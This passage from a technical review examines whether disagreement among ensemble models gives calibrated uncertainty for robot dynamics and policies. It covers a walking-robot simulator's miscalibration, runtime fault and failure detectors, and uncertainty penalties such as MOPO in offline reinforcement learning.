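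That figure could be misleading, because errors grow as a forecast gets longer, so a simple step counter would also rank them fairly well. Singh found that disagreement ranked errors better than the counter for every forecast length from 8 steps up. On 70 shorter stretches, disagreement had a linear correlation of 0.68 with error, compared with 0.40 for the size of the movement the model predicted. However, part of the correlation reflected differences between stretches. Over 368 steps, it fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after Singh removed the differences between stretches and between forecast steps. Disagreement was better at telling difficult walks from easy ones than at picking out the moment when a prediction went wrong. For forecasts of 8 and 32 steps, Singh could not establish that disagreement picked out such moments at all.

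The size of the disagreement was far from the size of the errors. A one-sigma interval is the prediction plus or minus one standard deviation, here the standard deviation of the five members' predictions. If errors follow a Gaussian with that standard deviation, 68% of outcomes fall inside the interval. The table gives the actual shares, averaged over all steps up to the length shown.

| Forecast length (steps) | Average error ÷ average spread | Outcomes within one sigma | Outcomes within two sigma |
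|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Gaussian | 0.8 | 68% | 95% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 16% | 30% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 14% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

A survey of learned simulators, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), recommends measuring coverage and disagreement as forecasts lengthen, as well as one step ahead. Most of the problem in Singh's data would not have been visible from the one-step figures alone. Still, 4.6% is a harsh standard for the original method. As Singh reads it, the method needs disagreement to reflect the error of a single step, so the fair figure is 16%.

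### Members that share most of their layers

The five members share one recurrent network, which summarizes the robot's recent history as a list of numbers. Each member also has its own small network, which turns that summary into a prediction. About 89% of each member's parameters are shared. As in any ensemble with shared layers, the members cannot disagree about something the summary leaves out, such as a slight slip of one foot.

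To measure the effect, Singh trained new models on eight of the walks and tested them on the other two. Some were ensembles with shared layers, and one was an ensemble of five separate models. At 100 steps, separate training raised one-sigma coverage from 8.2% to 15.3% and cut the ratio of error to spread from 10.5 to 5.2. The spread was 1.65 times larger and the error 1.23 times smaller, so most of the improvement in the ratio came from greater disagreement.

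Sharing may not account for the whole difference. The separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and received their training data in different orders. When Singh shrank the separate models to match the shared ensemble's parameter count, the ratio of error to spread still improved by a factor of 1.8, but the comparison was too small to confirm an effect of that size.

Training the models separately narrows the one-step gap but doesn't close it. The squared error averaged 7.6 times what the spread implied in ensembles with shared layers, and 2.6 times in ensembles of separate models. The remaining gap may come from mistakes that all the separate models make, which don't show up in their disagreement.

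### One average fed to every member

The second cause explains why the gap grows with the length of the forecast. Singh's evaluation of the released model follows the released code, which averages the five members' predictions after each step and gives all five that average as their next input. The members therefore start each step from the same input, so their disagreement reflects only that step.

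Suppose a robot moves forward 1.03 cm per step, and five ensemble members predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 cm. After one step, their average is wrong by 0.03 cm and their spread (standard deviation) is 0.014 cm, so the error is about twice the spread. After 100 steps, the average is wrong by 3 cm. If every member starts step 100 from the average position predicted after step 99, their spread is still 0.014 cm, and the error is 212 times the spread.

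If each member continues from its own predictions, their predicted positions for the robot after 100 steps are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 cm, with a spread of 1.4 cm. The error is about twice the spread, as it was after one step. The members' differences have accumulated along with the error, but the ensemble is still overconfident because every member underestimates the robot's speed.

Singh's results show the same pattern. The table gives one-sigma coverage at 100 steps.

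| Ensemble | Every member fed the average | Each member fed its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, 20 stretches | 4.6% | 33% |
| Singh's models with shared layers, 4 stretches | 8.2% | 46% |
| Singh's separate models, 4 stretches | 15.3% | 60% |

The 60% for separate models is close to the 68% target, but it comes from only four stretches of two walks, which is little evidence. A larger test held out each of the ten walks in turn. With separate inputs, coverage was 42% for ensembles with shared layers and 48% for ensembles of three separate models. In the released code for training policies, each simulated robot follows a single member of the ensemble, but Singh did not test this arrangement.

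### A loss that favours zero variance

Each member also outputs a standard deviation σ of its own, which should represent randomness in the robot's movements. In a standard ensemble, the training loss penalizes a σ that is too small for the errors. The released code uses a different loss. It draws a random sample from the member's prediction, μ + σε, where μ is the predicted mean and ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It then squares the difference between this sample and the true value y. On average, this gives

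E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

The loss is lowest at σ = 0 for any data. If a member's mean is typically wrong by 0.3, the loss is 0.18 when σ has the correct value of 0.3 and 0.09 when σ is zero. Training therefore pushes σ towards zero even when the outcomes are very noisy.

Li and colleagues had taken the low σ to mean that the robot's environment was not very random. To distinguish between the two explanations, Singh trained the same output layers on artificial data with noise that varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the released loss, σ was 22 times too small and hardly varied. With the standard loss, σ was typically about the right size but followed the variation in noise only weakly. In the released walking model, the average one-step error was 1,827 times larger than σ.

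The 4.6% coverage comes from disagreement alone, so this flaw did not cause it. When Singh trained separate models with the standard loss, the coverage of their disagreement was 15.5%, almost the same as the 15.3% with the released loss. The flaw matters to anyone who adds the members' own variances to their disagreement to get the total uncertainty, because those variances are almost zero. It seems to be rare. Of the ten public code repositories Singh found with the same kind of variance output, only one could train it with this loss, as an optional setting.

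### Rescaling the spread

If an ensemble's intervals are too narrow, an engineer can widen them by a factor measured on recorded data. For the released model, the factor that gives 68% coverage is about 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no single factor works for every forecast length. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each length on nine walks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each walk had been the test walk.

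| Forecast length (steps) | One-sigma coverage, multiplier from one step | One-sigma coverage, separate multipliers | Two-sigma coverage, separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Gaussian | 68.3% | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 37.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| 368 | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |

Separate multipliers that fit the middle 68% of errors corrected the one-sigma intervals but not the two-sigma ones, because very large errors were more common than in a bell curve. At 100 steps, 16.5% of outcomes fell outside the two-sigma interval instead of about 5%. These large errors matter most for a collision margin. If half of them were towards the wall, a planner with a two-sigma margin would face a risk of about 8% instead of the intended 2.3%. An engineer could fit a multiplier directly to the 95% interval,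 but would need more data because larger errors are rarer.

Even the one-sigma repair may not work on new walks. The released files do not record which walks the model trained on, so it may have trained on all ten. Singh's own models, tested on walks they had not seen, averaged 67% coverage at 100 steps, but only 72 of 180 individual checks showed calibration. The multipliers were right on average but often wrong for a particular walk. They are also specific to one model, since using another model's multipliers changed coverage by clearly more than ten percentage points in 52 of 72 comparisons.

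### How far the result reaches

Singh, an independent researcher working alone, studied ten walks by one robot, using one gait on flat ground. Singh trained no policy, so the test does not show whether the narrow intervals made any robot walk worse. In the test's favour, Singh's reconstruction reproduced the released model's calculations exactly before any training, and nearly all the decision rules were recorded before Singh saw the data they applied to.

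The released model may also be an unusually poor example. On the same two walks, its ratio of error to spread at 100 steps was 25.7, compared with 10.5 for Singh's reconstruction with the same architecture. Zymla and colleagues rebuilt the design independently and also found the released model less accurate than theirs on their data. The exact factors may not hold for other ensembles, but the causes apply to any ensemble built or run in the same way.

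None of these walks was far outside ordinary conditions, so the spread was too small even where an ensemble should do best. The same causes would remain in harsher conditions, since members with shared layers would still miss the same things and feeding them the average would still erase their accumulated differences. A multiplier fitted on flat ground also isn't guaranteed to work on ice. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) makes this point about conformal prediction, a related way of setting intervals from recorded errors. The robot must have crossed some ice before its data can show that ice makes predictions less certain.

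The gap between spread and error may widen or shrink in harsher conditions. It will shrink if the members' predictions diverge faster than their shared error grows, and widen if they all extend a drag curve in nearly the same straight line. The correlation of 0.90 also does not show that disagreement would still rank errors well in those conditions.

### Ranking on less familiar data

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ranking on data that differed more from the training data. They trained ensembles of dynamics models on recordings of two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper, controlled by policies with different levels of skill. They compared six uncertainty scores, including one that measures only disagreement, the largest difference between any two members' predictions.

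In the first test, an ensemble trained on recordings of one policy predicted the movements in recordings of another. In the second, more demanding test, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty for uncertainty, selected the ones whose rewards the model most overestimated, and replayed their movements in the true simulator. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the score and the squared error.

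| Test data | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of other policies | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Policies that exploit the model's errors | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Ranking remained good on the other policies' recordings. It became clearly worse for HalfCheetah when a policy exploited the model. Planners may have the same problem, because they also search for actions with good predicted results. Two of the six scores, both of which compared the members' whole probability distributions, did much worse than disagreement. One of them had almost no correlation with error in three of the four tests.

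Lu and colleagues also found that disagreement identified large errors better than it identified data far from the training set. The AUROC was 0.90 for finding the 10% of predictions with the largest errors and 0.77 for finding the 10% furthest from the training data. This supports using disagreement to judge predictions, since a dynamics model can be accurate far from its training data. It also means that low disagreement does not prove that conditions are close to those in training.

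These results concern only ranking. Lu and colleagues chose correlation measures that do not depend on scale, partly because the scores varied widely in size between methods. Good correlations in such tests therefore do not justify using disagreement as a margin in metres.

Correlations can also be much weaker. In *Stochasticity in Motion*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) used recordings of real traffic to study ensembles of three separately trained models that predict where nearby vehicles will drive. The linear correlation between disagreement and prediction error was between 0.23 and 0.28, so disagreement accounted for less than 8% of the variation in error. Total uncertainty, which also includes the randomness that each model predicts, had correlations from 0.27 to 0.39 and did somewhat better than disagreement in most ensembles.

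Some of this weakness is probably unavoidable. A driver at a junction may turn left or right, but the recording contains only one of those turns. Three ensemble members can correctly agree that both turns are equally likely, but their error still depends on which way the driver turned. The walking robot's next state is much less random, so more of the error there comes from the model itself.

Distelzweig and colleagues then made the scenes unfamiliar by reversing or shuffling a vehicle's past positions, blanking out half the history of every vehicle, or deleting three quarters of the lanes. The correlation between total uncertainty and error fell in most of the altered scenes. An ensemble of three different model designs did best, with a higher correlation than any of its members alone in every kind of altered scene. Its median disagreement also rose above the upper quartile for normal traffic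 in all but the scenes with blanked-out histories. Disagreement could therefore help flag an unusual scene even when uncertainty had become a poorer guide to which predictions in it were wrong.

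## Whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar conditions in time

A warning has to arrive while the machine can still recover, and false alarms have to be rare enough that the warning is worth acting on. Singh's correlation of 0.90 on the walking robot does not show that either condition is met, because it comes from complete recordings, while a running controller has to compare each new score with a threshold chosen in advance and decide at once.

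### Before the action and after it

An ensemble of dynamics models can provide two warnings. One is disagreement among the models' predictions, which the controller can compute before it acts. The other is prediction error, the distance between the predictions and the measured next state, which is available only after the action.

Prediction error can only be measured one update later, but for a controller that runs a hundred times a second, that delay is ten milliseconds and rarely matters. A bigger difference is that disagreement and prediction error respond to different problems. Suppose a motor loses a third of its power while a drone hovers in calm air. The state and the command are both familiar, so the ensemble members agree, but their prediction is wrong. Prediction error rises at the next update, while disagreement stays low until the drone has sunk into an unusual state.

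Suppose a planner considers a steep dive that the training flights never included. The ensemble members may disagree about the result before the drone tries the dive, whereas prediction error can be measured only afterward. Prediction error can reveal mistakes that all members share, but an ordinary gust also raises it.

### Nine faults on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared both warnings with six other detectors on a simulated spacecraft. A DQN lands the craft by firing one of three engines or none at each step. The researchers fitted every detector on 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Each fault began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps for an alarm.

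Four of the faults acted on the lander during the flight, for example by making an engine command stick or enlarging every movement. The other five altered the recorded observations afterwards, for example by adding noise or a delay. The policy never reacted to those false readings, so these five tests cover detection but not its effect on the flight.

The prediction-error detector draws several possible next states from each member of an ensemble. Its score is the squared distance from the true next state s′ to the nearest of them:

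e = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝₘₖ‖²

where ŝₘₖ is the k-th state drawn from member m. The score stays low if any member had considered the outcome possible, which makes the detector more tolerant of ordinary randomness.

Most scores also drift during a normal flight. Disagreement and four other scores were usually higher after step 166 than before it, and separated the two periods with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty flight with a normal flight at the same steps. The table gives averages over the nine faults.

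| What the detector measures | AUROC | Delay of the alarm (steps) | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of an ensemble | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Statistics of the last few steps | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Rarity of the current state | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Disagreement of an ensemble | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Distance from the average of normal flights | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
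| Separation of neighbouring flight paths | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

Disagreement ranked fourth by AUROC and did not rank first for any of the nine faults. The last column uses a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the steps after a fault. At that threshold, disagreement also flagged 64% of normal steps, while a detector that guessed at random would flag about 95%. Requiring 95% is a severe test, because a controller needs only one timely alarm per fault.

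The 132-step average delay and the 64% come from different alarm thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds for the delays using normal flights alone. The average delay is hard to interpret because a flight without any alarm counts as 334 steps. An average near 132 could mean that the alarm came after about 132 steps in every flight, or that it came immediately in 60% of flights and never in the rest. Disagreement's average delay was zero for at least one fault and 294 steps for another, so it probably caught some faults at once and mostly missed others.

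Even a poor detector can have a short delay. If a detector cannot recognize any fault but 1% of its scores exceed the threshold at random, it will still raise an alarm within 100 steps on average. For the hardest fault, which enlarged movements only while the main engine fired, accumulated deviation was the fastest detector at 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.470 was slightly worse than chance.

Prediction error had the best AUROC but the longest delay, mainly because its threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of normal transitions. Suppose normal scores are usually about 1, with a single peak of 10, and a fault raises them to about 3. Nearly every faulty score is then higher than nearly every normal one, but none exceeds the threshold of 10. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

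Pooling several steps may be a better remedy. When the fault enlarged every movement, the detector that used statistics of recent steps had an AUROC of 0.899 and raised its alarm after 27 steps. Prediction error had a higher AUROC, 0.927, but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The two detectors used different rules to set their thresholds, so pooling may explain only part of the difference in alarm time.

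All these results come from one policy on one simulated lander, and the detectors scored each flight after it ended. The delays are measured from the start of the fault, so they do not show whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a crash.

### Stronger faults

Mittag and colleagues tested whether extreme conditions are easier to detect than mild ones, as one might expect. They used one detector, prediction error, and one fault, which multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant factor.

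| Movement compared with normal | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 17% |

Detection improved steadily, but for prediction error this follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the model predicts a movement of 10 cm, multiplying the actual movement by 1.15 produces an error of 1.5 cm, and multiplying it by 2.2 produces an error of 12 cm.

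Disagreement is not tied so directly to the fault's strength. At the first faulty step, the state and action are still familiar, so disagreement is the same whether the factor is 1.15 or 2.2. A stronger fault pushes the lander into unfamiliar states sooner. The members may disagree more there, or they may converge, like the five policies that all command full throttle at extreme inputs. The test also doesn't report detection delays, and a stronger fault usually leaves less time to react.

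### Ensembles of policies and value functions

The lander's ensembles predict states, but many controllers contain only a policy and a value function. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, defined a disagreement score for each, both of which a controller can compute before it acts. For a policy that outputs N numbers, the score is

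U(s) = (1/N) Σⱼ std(aⱼ¹, …, aⱼᵏ)

where aⱼᵐ is member m's output for the j-th number and std is the standard deviation across the k members. For discrete actions they use the raw scores before the softmax, so very confident members can still disagree visibly. The value score is the standard deviation of the members' value estimates.

They also tried using the entropy and the highest probability of the averaged policy to detect unfamiliar states, but both were unreliable, as the example of the drone at the tree suggests.

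The same work identifies a conflict between good control and good detection. PPO is meant to learn from data that its current policy has just collected, but when four policies collect the data together, each also learns from flights that the others steered. Policies that stay similar learn well from this shared data but disagree too little to give good warnings, while larger differences between them improve the warnings but make the data less suitable for each policy.

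On simulated robots and Atari games, Bykovets and colleagues found that Masksembles best balanced high reward with good detection of unfamiliar conditions. Monte Carlo dropout and a standard ensemble of four networks had more trouble combining the two. In Masksembles, the ensemble members are overlapping parts of one network, and the designer sets how much they overlap.

PPO also narrows the range of familiar states. It trains only on recent data, so the networks can forget states that were common early in training. The training records would therefore overstate how many states are familiar to the final policy, and an alarm in a state from early training may be correct.

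### Unfamiliar scenes that cause no failure

A robot that stopped at every unfamiliar scene would often stop needlessly, because policies can handle many new situations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a detector that needs only a single policy and raises an alarm only when both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the movements its policy proposes are scattered.

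FIPER measures unfamiliarity by training one network to copy the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The copying error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations. FIPER measures scatter by sampling many movements for the same observation, sorting the positions into bins and computing the entropy of the counts. Movements that split cleanly between left and right fill only a few bins, so their entropy is low even though their variance is high. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps so that one odd camera image does not trigger an alarm.

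The tests covered three simulated and two real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. The table compares an alarm that requires both signs with one that requires either. Alarm times are shares of the maximum run length and cover only the failures that the detector caught.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Varies with time | 91% | 65% | 30% |
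| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either sign | Varies with time | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

With the time-varying threshold, an alarm triggered by either sign would catch every failure, but only because it would stop nearly every run, including 95 of every 100 successful ones, almost as soon as they began. Requiring both signs would interrupt 35 of every 100 successful runs and miss 9 of every 100 failures. The contrast is smaller if each rule uses the threshold that suits it best, since with a constant threshold the either-sign rule would interrupt 57 of every 100 successful runs. Still, the results support the claim that unfamiliarity alone predicts failure poorly.

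### Disagreement between policies that generate movements

Many recent robot policies use flow matching, which changes random noise x₀ in small steps until it becomes a sequence of movements x₁. At each step, the network receives the observation o and the partly finished sequence xₛ, where s runs from 0 to 1. It outputs a velocity v, the direction and speed of the next change.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how much the velocities of two or more policies differ, a score they call velocity-field disagreement (VFD). For members i and j and N steps, it is

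VFD(o) = (1/N) Σₛ [s / (1 − s)] · E‖vᵢ(xₛ, o) − vⱼ(xₛ, o)‖²

Member i generates the sequence, and both members output a velocity for the same half-finished xₛ at every step. The score sums the squared differences between these velocities, with more weight on later steps, and E averages over several random starts. With more than two members, the score also averages over all pairs.

The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last of ten steps. If two members' velocities differ by the same amount at every step, the last step contributes almost half of the total. The weight comes from a theorem that, with exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the two members' distributions of movements. The average of this divergence over pairs of members is approximately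 an upper bound on mutual information.

VFD solves the problem of the drone that can pass a tree on either side. If two members both give left and right an equal chance, their finished movements will often differ widely because one happens to go left and the other right. But their velocities for the same half-finished movement are identical, so VFD is zero. VFD is also zero if both members make the same confident mistake. That risk may be considerable for large policies, because pre-training several of them costs too much and the members are instead separately fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained policy.

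For failure detection, Römer and colleagues used a version of VFD that takes less computation, and calculated it each time the robot generated new movements. This version follows only the acting policy's sequence, so each other member has to compute just a few velocities. For every task, they recorded 20 successful runs (10 on the real robot), noted the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these peaks, without needing examples of failure. About one in ten successful runs under familiar conditions should then trigger a false alarm.

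The detector's tests covered a simulated pushing task, simulated household tasks with changes such as moved cameras or dimmed lights, and a real arm with new objects in the background. With two ensemble members, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged) was 64%, 79% and 73% in the three settings. The overall average of 72% was 8 percentage points above the best alternative, a detector called logpZO that measures how unusual the observations are.

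VFD gained this advantage by raising fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO. Together with the balanced accuracies, these figures imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. If a missed failure does much more harm than an unnecessary stop, logpZO could be the better choice.

VFD's alarms also came later. The table gives results for three of the changes to the household tasks, with alarm times as fractions of the longest run's duration.

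| Change | Alarm time, VFD | Alarm time, logpZO | Successful runs left alone, VFD | Successful runs left alone, logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 37% | 15% | 54% | 32% |
| Robot starts in a new position | 22% | 11% | 65% | 49% |
| Noise in the camera images | 30% | 9% | 66% | 31% |

VFD caught at least 90% of the failures in all three cases, and logpZO caught about 99%. Whether an alarm at 30% of a run is early enough depends on when the robot makes a mistake it cannot undo, such as knocking over a bottle. Neither VFD's tests nor FIPER's measured the time between the alarm and that mistake.

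The real robot made 15 movements a second and generated a new sequence after every 15, so its score changed only once a second. Computation added a smaller delay. Generating a sequence took 170 milliseconds, and VFD with two members added 89 milliseconds. Using four members added 251 milliseconds and raised balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%. In the two-member version, replacing the second member with a copy of the first with random noise added to its weights cut the added time to 29 milliseconds but reduced accuracy to 68%.

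VFD's 8-point advantage may be smaller, or disappear, against the complete FIPER detector. The comparison included FIPER's two scores separately but not the rule that combines them, which is meant to prevent false alarms in harmless unfamiliar scenes.

### One policy instead of two

Abe and colleagues found that one larger image classifier can match an ensemble, and a similar challenge now exists for robots. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, replaced the second policy with a direct measure of how far an observation is from the training data. They take the embedding z of an observation, the list of numbers by which the policy represents it internally, and compare it with the embeddings Z of training observations. The similarity of two embeddings is

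k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets the distance at which similarity fades. The uncertainty score, called kernel variance, is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here k(z, Z) lists the similarities between z and each training embedding, K contains the similarities among the training embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. This is the variance of a Gaussian process, the model that Dern and colleagues compared with ensembles.

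With a single training observation, the formula becomes u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.01, the score is 0.01 at that observation, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ, 0.98 at 2ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ. Far from all the data, every similarity is close to zero, so the score is close to 1. Ensemble members can agree far from their data because they extend the same straight line, but kernel variance always stays high far from the data in the embedding space. Because it levels off near 1, it hardly distinguishes an embedding at 3ℓ from one at 30ℓ.

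This guarantee concerns distance between embeddings, not between real situations. Like an ensemble with shared layers, the score misses any difference that the embedding leaves out. Keller and colleagues found an example when they shifted the robot's reported hand position by 3 cm. A score based on the policy's vision-language part detected the shift no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). VFD reached 0.62, and a separate score that used only the position readings and similar data reached 1.00. The eight numbers for the robot's own state probably had too little influence among the 2,880 that described the images and the instruction.

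Detection during operation was tested by changing something at step 100 of a simulated run and comparing the next 50 steps with those of an unchanged run from the same start. One kernel score used embeddings from the vision-language part, and the other used embeddings from the part that generates movements. The table gives the AUROC for some of the twelve changes and the average over all twelve.

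| Change during the run | Kernel variance, vision-language part | Kernel variance, movement part | VFD, two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise in both camera images | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Instruction reworded | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Target object removed | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Arm pushed | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Light dimmed to 40% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Camera bumped by 2 cm and 3 degrees | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
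| Average of all twelve | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

One policy therefore detected these changes about as well as two. The changes were all deliberate, with only two starting positions per task, and the test measured how well the changes were detected, not how well failures were predicted. Detecting a change can differ considerably from predicting a failure. Some changes that the movement-part score detected almost perfectly at the start of a run lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Changes to the scene, which the score detected only moderately well, lowered it by about 40 points.

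Kernel variance is also much faster to compute. Scoring 500 starting scenes on one graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the vision-language embeddings and 8.9 minutes with the movement embeddings. VFD took 38.8 minutes, almost 50 times as long as the faster of the two. The difference should be smaller during operation, because the version of VFD for failure detection increases the policy's running time by only about half.

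Keller and colleagues also criticize part of the evidence for VFD. Römer and colleagues had shown that tasks with higher VFD had lower success rates, but only three of the ten tasks they tested were in the policy's initial training data. When Keller and colleagues repeated the test, the rank correlation with failure was 0.75 for VFD and 0.77 for the vision-language kernel score. Counting each task's training demonstrations gave 0.82. A score could therefore do well on this test by separating tasks that were in the training data from those that were not, even if it gave no information about a particular scene.

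Within a single task, all the scores were weak at predicting from the starting scene whether a run would fail. After ten rounds of further training, the AUROC was 0.61 for the movement-part kernel score, 0.57 for the vision-language one and 0.55 for VFD. Part of the reason is that about 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score computed beforehand could predict.

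This criticism does not apply to VFD's failure-detection test, which set a separate threshold for each task and updated the score throughout the run. Keller and colleagues did not repeat that test with kernel variance, so it is unknown whether one policy can also match two at predicting failures.

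## Using disagreement as a penalty in training and planning

The fourth premise of the argument for ensembles is that acting on disagreement improves the result. One way to act on it is to lower the estimated reward where the models disagree, which steers the controller away from situations unlike their training data. Most research on this concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded data. The policy trains in a learned dynamics model or learns from value estimates, and without new experience to correct it, it tends to choose actions that the model or the estimates overrate.

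### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on imagined movements with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is the uncertainty of the dynamics model's prediction for action a in state s, and λ is the reward subtracted per unit of uncertainty.

The penalty has a mathematical justification. Let η(π) be the true expected total reward of a policy π, and η̂(π) the total that the model predicts. If the model knows the reward function, the two totals can differ only because the model predicts wrong next states. Let G(s, a) be the average true value of the next states that the model predicts, minus the average true value of the real next states. Then

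η̂(π) − η(π) = γ E[Σ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ)]

where E averages over imagined runs. G is unknown, but it can be bounded. If each reward lies between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds r_max / (1 − γ). The size of G is therefore at most this maximum times the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If u is never smaller than that share, setting λ = γ r_max / (1 − γ) gives

η(π) ≥ E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λuₜ)]

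The penalized total is then a lower bound on what the policy will earn in the real environment, so a policy that scores well in the model even with the penalty must also score well in reality. The bound is very cautious. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, λ is 99, so if the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes, the penalty is 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy earns at least η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π, where ε(π) is the discounted total of u along π's imagined runs. The trained policy therefore nearly matches any good policy that stays where the model is accurate. For policies that go far from the data, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

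The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, but an ensemble can't guarantee this. On the walking robot that Singh studied, disagreement was many times smaller than the error even in ordinary conditions. A larger λ would correct this if u were too small by the same factor everywhere, but the factor usually varies.

MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member outputs for its prediction, not to the disagreement between members. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. For most tasks they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 and reported the better final performance. Someone who has only recordings cannot choose λ this way.

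### How far from the data the penalty works

Yu and colleagues compared several penalties on simulated robots. Two of the tasks required behavior that the recordings did not show. The two-legged HalfCheetah had to jump, and the four-legged Ant had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. The table gives average total rewards.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, running | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
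|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | – |
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |

Neither practical penalty made any real difference on the familiar running task. Both helped greatly on the new tasks, though disagreement helped somewhat less than the predicted standard deviation. The score of −981 without a penalty exaggerates the benefit for jumping, because the six runs behind it varied widely (standard deviation 5,625). The older algorithm that MOPO extends also has no penalty, and it averaged 2,971 on jumping but only 14 on the Ant task, so the evidence that a penalty helps is more consistent for Ant.

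Larger changes of direction show where the benefit ends.

| Ant's new direction | Average in the recordings | Best in the recordings | Policy trained with MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45 degrees | 1,105 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60 degrees | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90 degrees | −902 | 839 | −503 |

The policy did better than the best recorded run at 30 degrees, but no better than the average run at 60 degrees. A penalty can stop a policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, but it cannot provide the missing information about how to run sideways.

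### Choosing the size of the penalty

Suppose a four-legged robot can stand, walk, or use a wild gait that scores well only because the dynamics model is wrong about it. The invented figures below show the penalized reward per step for three values of λ.

| Behaviour | Reward r | Uncertainty u | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild gait | 2.0 | 2.0 | **1.00** | 0.00 | −2.00 |
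| Walking | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | **0.20** | −0.60 |
| Standing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.00** |

Training favours the highest number in each column. A small penalty leads to the wild gait and a large one to standing still.

Li and colleagues found this pattern when they trained walking policies for ANYmal D inside their learned simulator, using the variance of the five members' predictions as u. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the simulator but failed under the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or more, the robot often stood in place or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 worked, so the usable range lay within a factor of four, and they warn that other tasks may need a different value.

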